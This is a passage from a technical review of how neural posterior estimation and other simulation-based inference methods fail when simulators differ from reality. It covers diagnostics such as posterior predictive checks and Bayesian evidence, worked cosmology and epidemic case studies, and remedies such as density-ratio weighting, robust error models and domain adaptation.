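An input can be correlated with large errors without causing them. For example, if a model makes large errors on noisy images, the noise may be responsible, or the images may come from a detector with another fault. With a simulator, the developer can change one setting at a time and keep the same random seed, so that nothing else differs. With real data, the developer can compare cases that have the same noise level but come from different detectors.

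Thiele describes a related test that does not require true answers. Cosmologists remove part of an observation, such as its small-scale detail or a patch of sky, and compare how much the posterior changes on real and simulated data. If removing small-scale detail changes the posterior far more on real data, the simulations may get a small-scale process wrong. A poorly trained network can also cause this difference.

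### Comparing the network with an exact method

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a posterior by repeatedly evaluating the assumed model's probability formula. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for neural posterior estimation, explains that a converged MCMC sampler returns the assumed model's posterior, even if that model describes reality badly. A neural network's estimate can deviate from this posterior when the real data differ from the simulations, so MCMC is a useful comparison.

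If the network and the MCMC sampler agree on a real observation, the network has approximated the posterior well, and any remaining error comes from the simulator or the prior. If they disagree, the network is probably extrapolating. The simulator may still be wrong, because a process missing from it may have caused the extrapolation. In the reaction-time experiment of Schmitt and colleagues, for example, the two methods disagreed because the simulator left out contaminated responses, such as the slow ones that occur when participants' minds wander.

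Many simulators have no usable probability formula, and the slower methods for them are only approximate. These methods can also give different results when the simulator is wrong. Kelly and colleagues show this with a simulator in which a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1 sets the correlation between neighboring values in a time series. The observed series came from a process with changing volatility and no such correlation, so the most sensible value is $\theta = 0$. They summarized each series by its variance and the covariance of neighboring values. The simulator's expected summaries are $(1+\theta^2, \theta)$, while those of the true process are about $(0.0007, 0)$, which no value of $\theta$ can match.

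Approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulations come closest to the observation, gave a posterior correctly concentrated around zero. A method that treats the summaries as normally distributed gave a posterior with several peaks away from zero, because it measures closeness relative to the summaries' spread. Neural posterior estimation did well, but a network trained to approximate the likelihood gave a posterior at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues say that such behavior is hard to predict. When approximate methods disagree, the developer cannot assume that the neural network is the one that is wrong.

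Another option is to run extra simulations that resemble the observation, retrain, and see whether the answer changes. A large change means the first network had too few examples near the observation. This test is impossible if no parameter setting produces anything similar, but that would be evidence against the simulator or its parameter range.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests whether the inferred parameters can reproduce the observation. The developer draws parameter values from the posterior instead of the prior, runs the simulator once per draw, and compares the results with the real data, usually through a few chosen statistics. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), posterior predictive checks are among the few diagnostics that can reveal a wrong simulator. They also work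 for a single real observation. But a check can fail either because the inference is inaccurate or because the simulator cannot produce the data. If an exact posterior is available, the developer can repeat the check with it to separate these explanations.

One reason a wrong posterior can pass the check is that the parameters can absorb the missing effect. In the earlier example of an instrument that adds 1 to every reading, suppose 100 readings of one object average 4. The simulator's posterior for the true value is 3.96 ± 0.10, although the correct estimate is 2.97. When new sets of 100 readings are simulated from this posterior, their averages centre on 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the observed average of 4 looks typical. The check passes even though the estimate is about ten posterior standard deviations too high.

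The check is also a poor test of the posterior's width. Deistler and colleagues note that a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly. Finally, the chosen statistics may be insensitive to the fault. For example, a check on the average of the readings would not detect an error in the shape of the simulated noise.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) observes that even when a test correctly rejects a model, the result gives limited guidance on how to build a better one, and that at best one can compare the predictions of several candidates.

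### Comparing rival simulators by their evidence

Such a comparison needs a measure of how well each simulator accounts for the data. The standard Bayesian measure is the evidence, the probability density that simulator $k$ gives to the observation before anyone fits its parameters:

$$p_k(x) = \int p_k(x \mid \theta)\,p_k(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two simulators' evidence. A flexible simulator spreads its probability over many outcomes, so a simpler one has higher evidence if both explain the observation equally well.

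Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, estimate the evidence by training a neural density estimator on simulated observations, without their parameters, and evaluating it at the real observation. They check the estimator by testing whether a classifier can distinguish its samples from the simulator's output. Their method can also test a single simulator, rejecting it if fewer than 5% of its simulations have lower evidence than the real data. The method does not use a posterior, so errors in the inferred parameters cannot affect it.

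In their first experiment, the observations were the share of a population of 100 that had fallen ill by each of ten time steps. The true simulator was the standard SIR model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover. They trained a separate density estimator for each of five models, using 2,000 simulations per model, and tested all five estimators on 1,000 data sets from the SIR model.

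| Candidate model | Difference from the true model | Rejected at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| SIR | None | 3.6% |
| SIRS | Recovered people can lose immunity | 3.7% |
| SEIR | Infection has an incubation period | 35.1% |
| SI | Nobody recovers | 41.9% |
| Constant hazards | The risk does not depend on how many are infected | 42.0% |

The test therefore missed each wrong model more than half the time. Chatha and colleagues suspect that many data sets were ambiguous, for instance because no outbreak occurred. If people lose immunity very slowly, an SIRS epidemic also looks just like an SIR epidemic. In 40 to 50% of trials, the Bayes factors favored the true model over each of the other three wrong models by more than 100 to 1.

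Posterior predictive error did much worse. Selecting the model with the lowest average squared difference between predicted and observed values would have picked the constant-hazards model in 90% of trials and the SI model in the rest, and so never the true one. For predictions $x$ and an observation $x_o$, this score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - x_o)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x] - x_o\big)^2.$$

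The score penalizes a model for the spread of its predictions even if the spread is correct. The true model scored 0.163 and the constant-hazards model 0.085, and Chatha and colleagues suggest that the score favors simple models with little variation. Not every predictive check has this fault.

A second experiment compared a model in which all ages are equally susceptible with one in which susceptibility varies by age. When susceptibility was equal, Bayes factors above 3.2 favored the correct model in 53% of trials and the wrong one in 6%. When it varied, the figures were 65% and 10%.

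They then applied the method to real data from the 1971 influenza outbreak on Tristan da Cunha, which came in two waves and infected 273 of the 284 islanders, 92 of them twice. They compared six models with different mechanisms for reinfection and a baseline without any. All seven gave predictions that were almost unbiased on average, and five had similar total errors. After correction for multiple tests, the evidence test rejected none of them at the 5% level, not even the baseline, although a third of the islanders had fallen ill twice. The Bayes factors, however, gave strong evidence against the baseline. They ranked highest the models in which recovered people gain lasting immunity only after a delay or the virus mutates. An earlier analysis by Camacho and colleagues had also favored delayed immunity but had ranked mutation in the middle.

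A developer could use the evidence for diagnosis by comparing the original simulator with two alternatives, one with a wider prior and the same physics, the other with the same prior and an added process. The alternative that does better indicates the more likely cause. The comparison cannot identify a process missing from all three simulators, and it becomes difficult with large observations. Chatha and colleagues, for example, had to shorten the influenza series from 59 values to 20.

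### The procedure applied to CAMELS-CROCODILE

In September 2026, Nagamine and colleagues published a detailed diagnosis of a failed transfer between simulators. Genel and colleagues had trained a graph neural network on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations to infer the matter density $\Omega_{\rm m}$ and the clustering amplitude $\sigma_8$ from galaxies' positions and velocities. Nagamine and colleagues applied it unchanged to 201 simulations from CAMELS-CROCODILE, their new suite, which models galaxy formation differently. Because both datasets were simulated, they knew the true $\Omega_{\rm m}$ and $\sigma_8$ for every simulation.

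They first made sure the two sets of galaxies were comparable. The training catalogs included every galaxy with at least 20 star particles, the units in which the simulation represents stars. In CROCODILE, the mass of these particles varies with a simulation setting, so the same rule would have selected different galaxies in different runs. They used a stellar mass threshold instead. On the first 128 simulations, loosening this threshold changed the typical error by at most 5%.

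For step 1, they separated the 155 simulations with no more galaxies than the largest training example (24,396) from the 46 with more.

| Quantity | Error on IllustrisTNG | Error on all 201 | Error on the 155 in range | Squared error relative to stated variance, all 201 | The same, 155 in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Omega_{\rm m}$ | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.053 | 30 | 4.6 |
| $\sigma_8$ | 0.093 | 0.124 | 0.107 | 25 | 22 |

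The averages for all 201 simulations leave out three extreme cases per parameter. Including them makes the ratios 56 for $\Omega_{\rm m}$ and 265 for $\sigma_8$. The excluded cases all lie outside the training range, so they do not affect the last column.

For $\Omega_{\rm m}$, the result is mostly as expected for shifted inputs. The 46 simulations outside the range account for about 88% of the total squared error, and the error among the rest is 1.5 times its value on IllustrisTNG. For $\sigma_8$, restricting the test to simulations inside the range hardly helps. The error there is only 15% larger than on IllustrisTNG, but the squared errors still average 22 times the predicted variance. Both figures can hold only if the network predicted a standard deviation below 0.023, less than a quarter of the typical error, for at least some of these simulations.

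Several controls correspond to step 2. The first used 27 CROCODILE simulations with the same standard settings but different random starting conditions, each with about 6,000 galaxies. The network's average errors were only 0.013 for $\Omega_{\rm m}$ and 0.028 for $\sigma_8$, and the squared errors were 1.1 and 1.4 times the predicted variance. Changing the simulation code was therefore not enough to make the network fail.

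Another control varied how many star particles each gas particle can produce, while the cosmology and random seed stayed the same. The number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200. The network's estimate of $\Omega_{\rm m}$ fell from 0.34 to 0.31, and its estimate of $\sigma_8$ rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a change of about 2.5 times the stated uncertainty. This explains why the worst failures in crowded simulations were underestimates of $\Omega_{\rm m}$, even though galaxy numbers increase with matter density. The network gave values of 0.07 to 0.12 for several simulations with true values of about 0.35 to 0.5. It receives the logarithm of the galaxy number as an input and already lowers $\Omega_{\rm m}$ as this number grows within the training range. The failures look like the same response continued far outside that range.

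Nagamine and colleagues also checked whether the strength of supernova explosions could directly explain the $\Omega_{\rm m}$ errors. Two settings that control this strength correlated with the error at 0.28 and 0.27. After controlling for the number of galaxies, the correlations fell to 0.00 and −0.12. Among the simulations in range, the quarter with the largest $\Omega_{\rm m}$ errors did not differ significantly from the others in any of the 26 simulation settings.

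They conclude that extrapolation in galaxy number accounts for most of the $\Omega_{\rm m}$ failure. The controls support this well, but they do not show that the IllustrisTNG relation would hold for more crowded catalogs, since the training set contains none. CROCODILE's different physics also partly explains why it produces so many galaxies. The immediate cause of the failure was a lack of training examples, but wider parameter ranges in IllustrisTNG might not have supplied the right ones.

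Extrapolation in galaxy number cannot explain the $\sigma_8$ overconfidence inside the range. Nagamine and colleagues suggest that the network's sensitivity to galaxy number also causes this overconfidence. At a fixed cosmology, the number of galaxies varies strongly with the effects of stars and black holes, and the network attributes these changes in number to $\sigma_8$. This would be missing domain knowledge, because the same cosmology leads to different galaxies in the two simulators. This explanation is more likely, but a catalog with a familiar number of galaxies may still be unusual in other ways, such as how the galaxies cluster. If the overconfidence remained after training on many more IllustrisTNG simulations, a lack of examples would be an unlikely cause.

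Nagamine and colleagues did not report results for the other three steps. A posterior predictive check on galaxy number would probably flag the 46 simulations outside the range, since none of the 1,024 training simulations produced so many galaxies. It could easily miss the $\sigma_8$ errors inside the range, where a wrong $\sigma_8$ can compensate for the different physics. In a real survey, astronomers could notice an excess of galaxies, but they could not calculate any of the errors in the table.

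### What unlabeled observations cannot settle

Even unlimited real observations without known answers cannot always separate a changed population from a missing process. Suppose the developer knows the distribution of real inputs $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ exactly. Choose any relation $r(y \mid x)$ between input and answer, and define

$$p(y) = \int p_{\text{real}}(x)\,r(y \mid x)\,dx, \qquad p(x \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)\,r(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

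This is a possible population and a possible process that turns answers into observations. Together they produce exactly the observed inputs, whichever relation $r$ was chosen. A diagnostic that uses only simulations and unlabeled observations has the same data for every $r$, so it must give the same result each time, and that result must be wrong for some choices of $r$.

Suppose the simulator has a population of $N(0,1)$ and noise of $N(0,1)$, but the real readings follow $N(1,2)$. Either the population has moved to $N(1,1)$ and the instrument behaves as simulated, or the population is unchanged and the instrument adds 1. For a reading of 4, the correct estimate is 2.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Repeated readings of each object cannot distinguish the two cases, because the instrument would add 1 to all of them. Simulators of the two cases give every possible data set the same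 marginal likelihood, so their Bayes factor is always 1.

The influenza study had a similar problem. Few reported cases can mean that the virus spreads poorly or that many cases go unreported, and Chatha and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to tell the two apart. For five of the seven models, the inferred reporting rate was very uncertain.

Unlabeled data can still rule out some explanations. If the readings had a variance of 0.5, the simulator would be wrong for any population, because its noise alone has a variance of 1. Outside knowledge can rule out others. If laboratory tests have shown that the instrument is accurate, the shift in the readings must come from the population.

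### Evidence that can separate the causes

Real observations with known true values give the most direct evidence. In the example, the difference between the reading and the true value averages 0 if the population has shifted and 1 if the instrument has an offset. The difference has a standard deviation of 1, so 16 labeled readings give its average with a standard error of 0.25. The labeled objects need not be typical of the population, because the instrument's offset is the same for all of them.

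A second instrument can reveal the offset even if nobody knows the true values. If both instruments are equally noisy and only one adds 1, their readings of the same object differ by 1 on average, and 32 objects are enough to measure this to within 0.25. The comparison does not show which instrument is wrong, and an offset that both share cancels out.

A third option is a controlled intervention, if the developer can set the true value to zero, for instance by blocking the signal. The readings will then average 1 if the instrument adds 1 and 0 if it does not. Raising every true value by a known amount would not help, since the readings would rise equally in both cases. The intervention has to fix the true value or switch off the suspected process.

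Cosmologists cannot set the universe's $\sigma_8$ or look up its true value, so they depend on comparing independent estimates. Nagamine and colleagues note that the cosmic microwave background, radiation from the early universe, has helped to determine the main cosmological parameters to within a few percent. If an estimate of $\sigma_8$ from galaxies strongly disagreed with the one from the microwave background, that would be a reason to suspect the galaxy simulations, provided that the standard cosmological model behind both estimates is right.

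## Correcting the mismatch or declining to answer

The remedies for covariate shift use only the simulator and the real inputs. The remedies for missing domain knowledge also need known answers or assumptions about the simulator's error. If the developer has neither, it may be best for the model to give no answer.

### Simulating more where the real inputs lie

If a model predicts outcomes from chosen settings, as the hot-rolling surrogates do, the developer can run the simulator at the settings that occur in practice. This is harder when the network infers parameters, because its inputs are the simulator's outputs. The developer could draw parameters only from a promising range, but the network would then learn this narrower prior unless the training corrected for it.

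Another way is to draw parameters from the original prior and give more weight to simulations that resemble the real observation. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* calls this preconditioning and shows that it needs no correction. If a simulation with summary statistics $s$ gets weight $w(s)$, then

$$p_w(\theta \mid s) = \frac{w(s)\,p(\theta, s)}{\int w(s)\,p(\theta', s)\,d\theta'} = p(\theta \mid s).$$

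The weight depends only on $s$, so it cancels in the posterior, but it does not cancel for a network that learns $p(s \mid \theta)$ instead. Removing simulations can help even without adding new ones, because wide priors often produce absurd results. In one model of a nerve cell, 99.98% of the simulations contained undefined features.

This approach can require many runs. In case 1 of the worked example, getting 1,000 simulations with $x$ above 4 takes about 430,000 runs.

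### Weighting by the density ratio

If new simulations are too expensive, the developer can reweight the existing ones by the density ratio $w(x) = p_{\text{real}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Under covariate shift,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell\big],$$

provided that the simulations cover every region where real inputs occur. Shimodaira proposed this weighting in the paper that defined covariate shift. It helps most when the model is too simple to fit well everywhere, since the weights make it fit well where the real inputs lie. If the model can express the true relation, weighting mainly adds noise.

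A classifier trained to tell real inputs from simulated ones also provides the ratio. If it gives input $x$ a probability $h(x)$ of being real, then

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{real}}}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)},$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{real}}$ are the numbers of simulated and real inputs used to train the classifier. With equal numbers, a probability of 0.9 means a weight of 9. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, point out that a ratio can be simpler than either density. If two complicated distributions are identical, for example, their ratio is 1 everywhere. They consider it an open question whether estimating ratios is better in general.

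Weighting becomes less efficient as the distributions move apart, because a few simulations get most of the weight. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}.$$

If the simulated inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and the real ones $N(\delta,1)$, then $w(x) = e^{\delta x - \delta^2/2}$ and the denominator is $e^{\delta^2}$. 10,000 weighted simulations therefore have an effective sample size of about 3,679, 183 and 1 for shifts of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations, respectively.

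### Weighted conformal prediction

The density ratio can also correct prediction intervals. Ordinary conformal prediction measures a model's errors $|y_i - \hat y(x_i)|$ on $n$ held-back simulations and uses roughly their 90th percentile as the half-width of a 90% interval. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace this percentile with a weighted one. For a new input $x$, the error on simulation $i$ counts with weight

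$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The remaining weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite error that stands in for the unknown error on the new input.

The resulting intervals contain the true answer in at least 90% of cases, however poor the model is. This guarantee has three main conditions. The relation $p(y \mid x)$ must be the same in the simulations and in reality, the simulations must cover all the real inputs, and the density ratio must be known exactly. In practice, developers estimate the ratio, so the coverage is only approximate. Coverage is also averaged over inputs, so it can be below 90% for some of them.

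When the imaginary error gets more than 10% of the weight, a 90% interval becomes infinite. With 10,000 held-back simulations and the normal distributions above, this happens for almost no real inputs at a shift of 1, about 0.6% at a shift of 2, and roughly 20% at a shift of 3. An infinite interval is as useless a prediction as the rescue-robot sets that included every class, but it correctly indicates that the simulations contain too little information.

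If the simulator lacks a process, the guarantee does not hold, because the held-back errors are calculated from the simulator's answers. In case 4 the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so weighting changes nothing.

### An explicit discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, addressed missing knowledge by adding the simulator's error to the statistical model. In simplified form, a real measurement at setting $z$ is

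$$x(z) = \eta(z, \theta) + \delta(z) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator's prediction, $\delta$ is its systematic error, or discrepancy, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior and inferred it together with $\theta$.

The data constrain only the sum of $\eta$ and $\delta$. Suppose a simulator predicts a response of $\theta z$ to a load $z$, and the real measurements follow $1.2z$. Then $\theta$ could be 1.2 with no discrepancy, or 1 with a discrepancy of $0.2z$, and both fit any number of measurements equally well. If the discrepancy's slope has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 and $\theta$ has a flat prior, the posterior for $\theta$ stays at 1.2 ± 0.3 even with unlimited data. Without the discrepancy term, the posterior would narrow to 1.2 and exclude 1 even if that were the true value.

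In this example, the discrepancy term leaves the estimate unchanged but prevents false certainty. To improve the estimate, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a setting where the simulator is known to be accurate.

### Robust neural posterior estimation

Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, apply an error term to the summary statistics. Their method assumes that the observed summaries $y$ are a corrupted version of summaries $x$ that the simulator could have produced. It has six steps:

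1. Draw parameters from the prior and run the simulator on each (50,000 times in their experiments).
2. Train the usual network $q(\theta \mid x)$.
3. Train a second network $q(x)$ to estimate how common each set of summaries is in the simulations.
4. Choose an error model $p(y \mid x)$. Ward and colleagues give each summary a 50% chance of being almost exactly right and a 50% chance of having an error from a wide distribution that allows extreme values.
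5. Draw many "denoised" summaries $\tilde x$ by MCMC, with probability proportional to $p(y \mid \tilde x)\,q(\tilde x)$.
6. Feed each $\tilde x$ to the first network, draw parameters from its output, and pool the draws.

The result approximates

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x \mid y)\,dx.$$

The method needs only one real observation and no known answers. It also estimates the probability that each summary is wrong, which can help find the missing process. In an epidemic model, for instance, it singled out the correlation between successive days' infections, which a reporting delay had distorted by moving 5% of weekend cases to Monday.

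The next table gives the average squared error over 1,000 test observations per problem. The parameters are scaled so that always guessing the prior mean would give an average squared error of about 1.

| Quantity | What the simulator lacks | Standard network | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution | Its variance is 2, not 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Ten means | Extra noise in all ten measurements | 0.75 | 0.70 |
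| Infection rate | Weekend reporting delay | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Recovery rate | Weekend reporting delay | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Number of cells | Necrosis in tumors | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Number of tumor centers | Necrosis in tumors | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Cancer cells per center | Necrosis in tumors | 1.92 | 1.21 |

A small reporting delay made the standard network's estimates of infection rates worse than guesses, and the robust method removed most of that error. It helped much less with the ten means, because the extra noise affected every summary and the error model is designed for isolated errors. Even the robust estimate of cancer cells per center was worse than a guess. When the simulator was right, the robust posteriors were slightly too wide.

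The method can correct only errors that make the summaries unusual. In case 3, where the instrument adds 1, a reading of 1 is common in the simulations, so nothing indicates that the method should lower it.

*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adds the weighting described earlier. It either runs a short round of approximate Bayesian computation or trains decision trees to predict the parameters. With the trees, a simulation gets more weight the more often it lands in the same final branch as the real observation. Both networks then train on the weighted simulations, and steps 4 to 6 are unchanged.

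One test used 200 values from a Weibull distribution, which produces only positive values, with 5% of them replaced by mostly negative numbers. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the target over 100 data sets, with 20,000 simulations for each. The target is the shape parameter that best matches the expected mean and variance of the contaminated data.

| Method | Coverage | Typical error |
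|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0% | 1.01 |
| Robust method alone | 30% | 5.29 |
| Weighting alone (short run or trees) | 17% or 19% | 0.46 or 0.40 |
| Both, with the short run | 98% | 0.09 |
| Both, with the trees | 85% | 0.07 |

The robust method alone had larger errors than the standard network. The prior allowed such extreme simulations that neither network trained well, and robustness to a wrong simulator could not make up for poor training. The combined method with trees also gave the closest fit, or tied for it, to the real growth curves of four pancreatic tumors in mice. This does not show that its parameter estimates are accurate, because the true growth parameters are unknown and a wrong simulator can also fit well.

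### Learning the error model from real observations

Ward and colleagues had to choose their error model in advance. With many real observations, a developer can learn the error model from the data, even without known answers. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* first trains a network to imitate the simulator. It then adjusts a normal error distribution, together with the posterior network, so that simulated data plus error give the real observations a high probability. Finally, it holds the error distribution fixed and trains the posterior network further on simulations with errors drawn from that distribution added.

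The experiments used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabeled observations. The table shows the average difference between actual and stated coverage, where negative values mean overconfidence. The "aligned" network was trained to give simulated and real observations similar summaries.

| Problem | Standard | Aligned | Error model fixed in advance | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor cells with necrosis | −0.44 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
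| Epidemic with reporting delay | −0.45 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum with extra noise | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stars from a different population | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The learned error model had the most consistent coverage, although it overestimated uncertainty for the pendulum. Its point estimates for the pendulum were less accurate than the standard network's, with a standardized error of 0.09 compared with 0.06. The learned error model was stable with more than about 100 real observations but had poor coverage with very few.

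### Calibration with a few known answers

*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of real observations with known parameters to adjust the part of the network that summarizes observations, so that each one's summary is close to that of a simulation with the same parameters. The method then matches new real observations to simulations by optimal transport, which pairs the items in two collections so that the total distance is as small as possible. The posterior for a real observation is a weighted mixture of the posteriors for its matched simulations.

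They report informative, well-calibrated intervals on four synthetic and two real problems. The method assumes that the matched simulations retain all the information the real observation contains about the parameters. Ruhlmann and colleagues' correction, which also uses labeled cases, does not need this assumption. *Learned Error Models* argues that a labeled set is a strong requirement and often unavailable.

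### Varied simulators and domain adaptation

Developers who cannot determine the simulator's error can train on many versions of the simulator. In the instrument example, suppose the training simulations add a random offset from $N(0,1)$ to each reading. The network then learns the answer $x/3$ with a standard deviation of 0.82, instead of $x/2$ with 0.71. If the real instrument adds 1, coverage of the 90% interval rises from 82% to 90%. If the real instrument adds nothing, the typical error rises by only about 5%. This method requires no real observations, but developers must think of the effect and choose a realistic range for it.

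Domain adaptation uses unlabeled real observations to make the network respond to simulated and real data in the same way. Kelly and colleagues describe a version that adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta \mid h(x))\big] + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2\big[h(x_{\text{sim}}),\, h(x_{\text{real}})\big].$$

Here $h$ is the summary network, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more robustness but discards more information. Schmitt and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, acts only on the simulations, so that unusual real observations stand out. Alignment removes the differences that their check is meant to detect, so a developer who aligns the summaries should run the check on other summaries.

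A simpler option is to remove summaries that the simulator gets wrong. Similarly, de Santi and colleagues' network transferred better without stellar masses. Kelly and colleagues note that discarding information irrelevant to the question can make inference more robust.

### The galaxy-cluster study

Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, compared both approaches for estimating the masses of galaxy clusters from X-ray observations. They trained on 1,041 clusters from the Magneticum simulation. To stand in for real observations, they used a test set of 986 views of 329 clusters from IllustrisTNG, which has different physics and more realistic telescope effects.

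They trained three networks:

- A plain network learned from the Magneticum clusters as they were.
- A second network learned from 4,200 altered copies, in which random changes to temperature and gas mass represented uncertainty about the physics.
- An adaptation network compressed each cluster to three numbers. It had to reconstruct clusters from both simulations from these numbers, but it learned masses only from Magneticum.

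For comparison, they used a traditional formula that predicts mass from gas mass times temperature.

| Method | Scatter on Magneticum | Scatter on IllustrisTNG | Average bias on IllustrisTNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6.10% | 7.45% | about 5% too low |
| Added scatter | 7.83% | 8.39% | about 5% too low |
| Adaptation network | 7.67% | 7.59% | about 7% too low |
| Traditional formula | 7.38% | 5.39% | none, by construction |

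Adding scatter did about as well as the dedicated adaptation network, with slightly more scatter and slightly less bias in its mass estimates. Neither did better than the plain network. The adaptation network's one advantage was that its scatter on Magneticum correctly predicted its scatter on IllustrisTNG. Its summaries of the two sets of clusters overlapped almost completely in a plot, yet its mass estimates were biased. Ntampaka and colleagues conclude that such overlap is probably not a sufficient test of accuracy.

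The traditional formula succeeded partly because it was fitted to the true masses of the test clusters, which made the comparison unequal. Astronomers can do something similar for real clusters by using the bending of light by gravity to measure their masses independently. The same measurements could remove the networks' bias. But Ntampaka and colleagues point out that cosmological parameters can't be calibrated, because there is only one universe to measure.

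This result shows that a developer should compare an adaptation method with a plain network on a test simulator before relying on the method. It comes from one pair of simulations, so it is not evidence that domain adaptation generally fails.

### How alignment can change what a parameter means

*Learned Error Models* cites a 2025 evaluation by Elsemüller and colleagues in raising a more basic objection, that domain adaptation can change what the inferred parameter means. The network may adjust its answers to reproduce the observations rather than to recover the physical quantity.

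In the worked example, a simple form of alignment would subtract a constant from the real readings so that their average matches the simulated average. In case 3, where the instrument adds 1, this removes exactly the right amount. In case 2, where the real population averages 2 instead of 0, it removes a true difference between the populations and doubles the error.

The next table compares this alignment with three other remedies. The new prior comes from fitting the population to the real readings, and the learned error is normally distributed with mean zero. The last column subtracts the model's average error on ten representative labeled cases. Each cell gives the typical error and the coverage of the 90% interval. The best possible result is a typical error of 0.71 with 90% coverage.

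| Cause | No remedy | New prior | Learned error | Alignment | Ten labeled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: different population | 1.22, 59% | 0.71, 90% | 1.87, 42% | 2.12, 12% | 0.74, 88% |
| Case 3: instrument adds 1 | 0.87, 82% | 1.22, 59% | 0.82, 90% | 0.71, 90% | 0.74, 88% |
| Case 4: both, canceling | 1.22, 59% | 1.22, 59% | 1.22, 59% | 1.22, 59% | 0.74, 88% |

Applying a remedy for the wrong cause can give worse results than applying none. In case 2, the learned error model fits the difference in population as noise, although the same kind of method did well on the stars from a different population. In case 4, the three remedies that rely on unlabeled readings have no effect. Ten labeled readings help in every case, partly because the error here is the same for all readings. If the error varied with the reading, the correction would need more labels.

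*Learned Error Models* responds to the objection by modeling the corruption explicitly and assuming that it does not change what the parameters mean. The developer can then check whether the learned error is plausible. But the paper acknowledges that any method without labels depends on its assumptions about the mismatch. Another precaution, if independent measurements are available, is to match the simulated and real populations on known properties before aligning them.

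### Estimating the best fit of a wrong model

Tomaselli and colleagues accept that the simulator is wrong and change the question. Their target is the parameter value whose simulated distribution $p_\theta$ is closest to the real one,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, d(p_\theta, p_{\text{real}}),$$

for a chosen distance $d$, such as the MMD. To find a confidence set, they split the real data in two and use one half to find a good candidate $\hat\theta$. On the other half, they test whether each $\theta$ fits at least as well as $\hat\theta$, and they keep every value that the test does not reject. The best-fitting value passes this test with the intended probability even if no value fits well. Their paper covers independent observations only.

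One experiment fitted a normal distribution with the wrong shape and width to skewed data. Over 50 repetitions, the new method's 95% intervals contained the best-fitting value 98 to 100% of the time, depending on the distance used to define the best fit. Standard likelihood intervals contained the same values 0 to 16% of the time. The new intervals were also 6 to 11 times as wide as the likelihood intervals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the likelihood intervals, which are designed to contain the best fit under a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

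This target is useful for summarizing data or choosing the least inaccurate version of a simulator. It does not help a researcher who needs the actual value of a physical quantity, which is why Ruhlmann and colleagues objected to best-fitting values.

### When to withhold an answer

If no correction is reliable, the developer can let the model answer only some cases. In an early study of this approach under shift, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a question-answering model on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from other sources. They used familiar questions and questions of one other kind to train a second model to predict whether the first model's answer was right. The system could then answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when the first model's own probabilities were used to choose which questions to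 answer.

Developers of simulation-trained models can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, using labeled cases from a second simulator. The second model then learns from the first model's errors under shift as well as from its uncertainty estimates. It may still fail on kinds of shift that neither simulator contains.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) considers a wider setting, in which classifiers receive altered versions of familiar inputs as well as inputs from unknown classes. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) runs diagnostics on the fast network's posterior for each data set. When a data set fails them, it uses MCMC, a slower method, instead of declining to answer.

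Which option is best depends on the costs and on the cause of the problem. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 units, no answer costs 25, an MCMC run costs 5, and a new measurement that settles the question costs 20. The expected costs per case might then be:

| Type of case | Network's answer | MCMC | New measurement | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar; network wrong 2% of the time | 2 | 7 | 20 | 25 |
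| Few simulations nearby; network wrong 30%, MCMC 2% | 30 | 7 | 20 | 25 |
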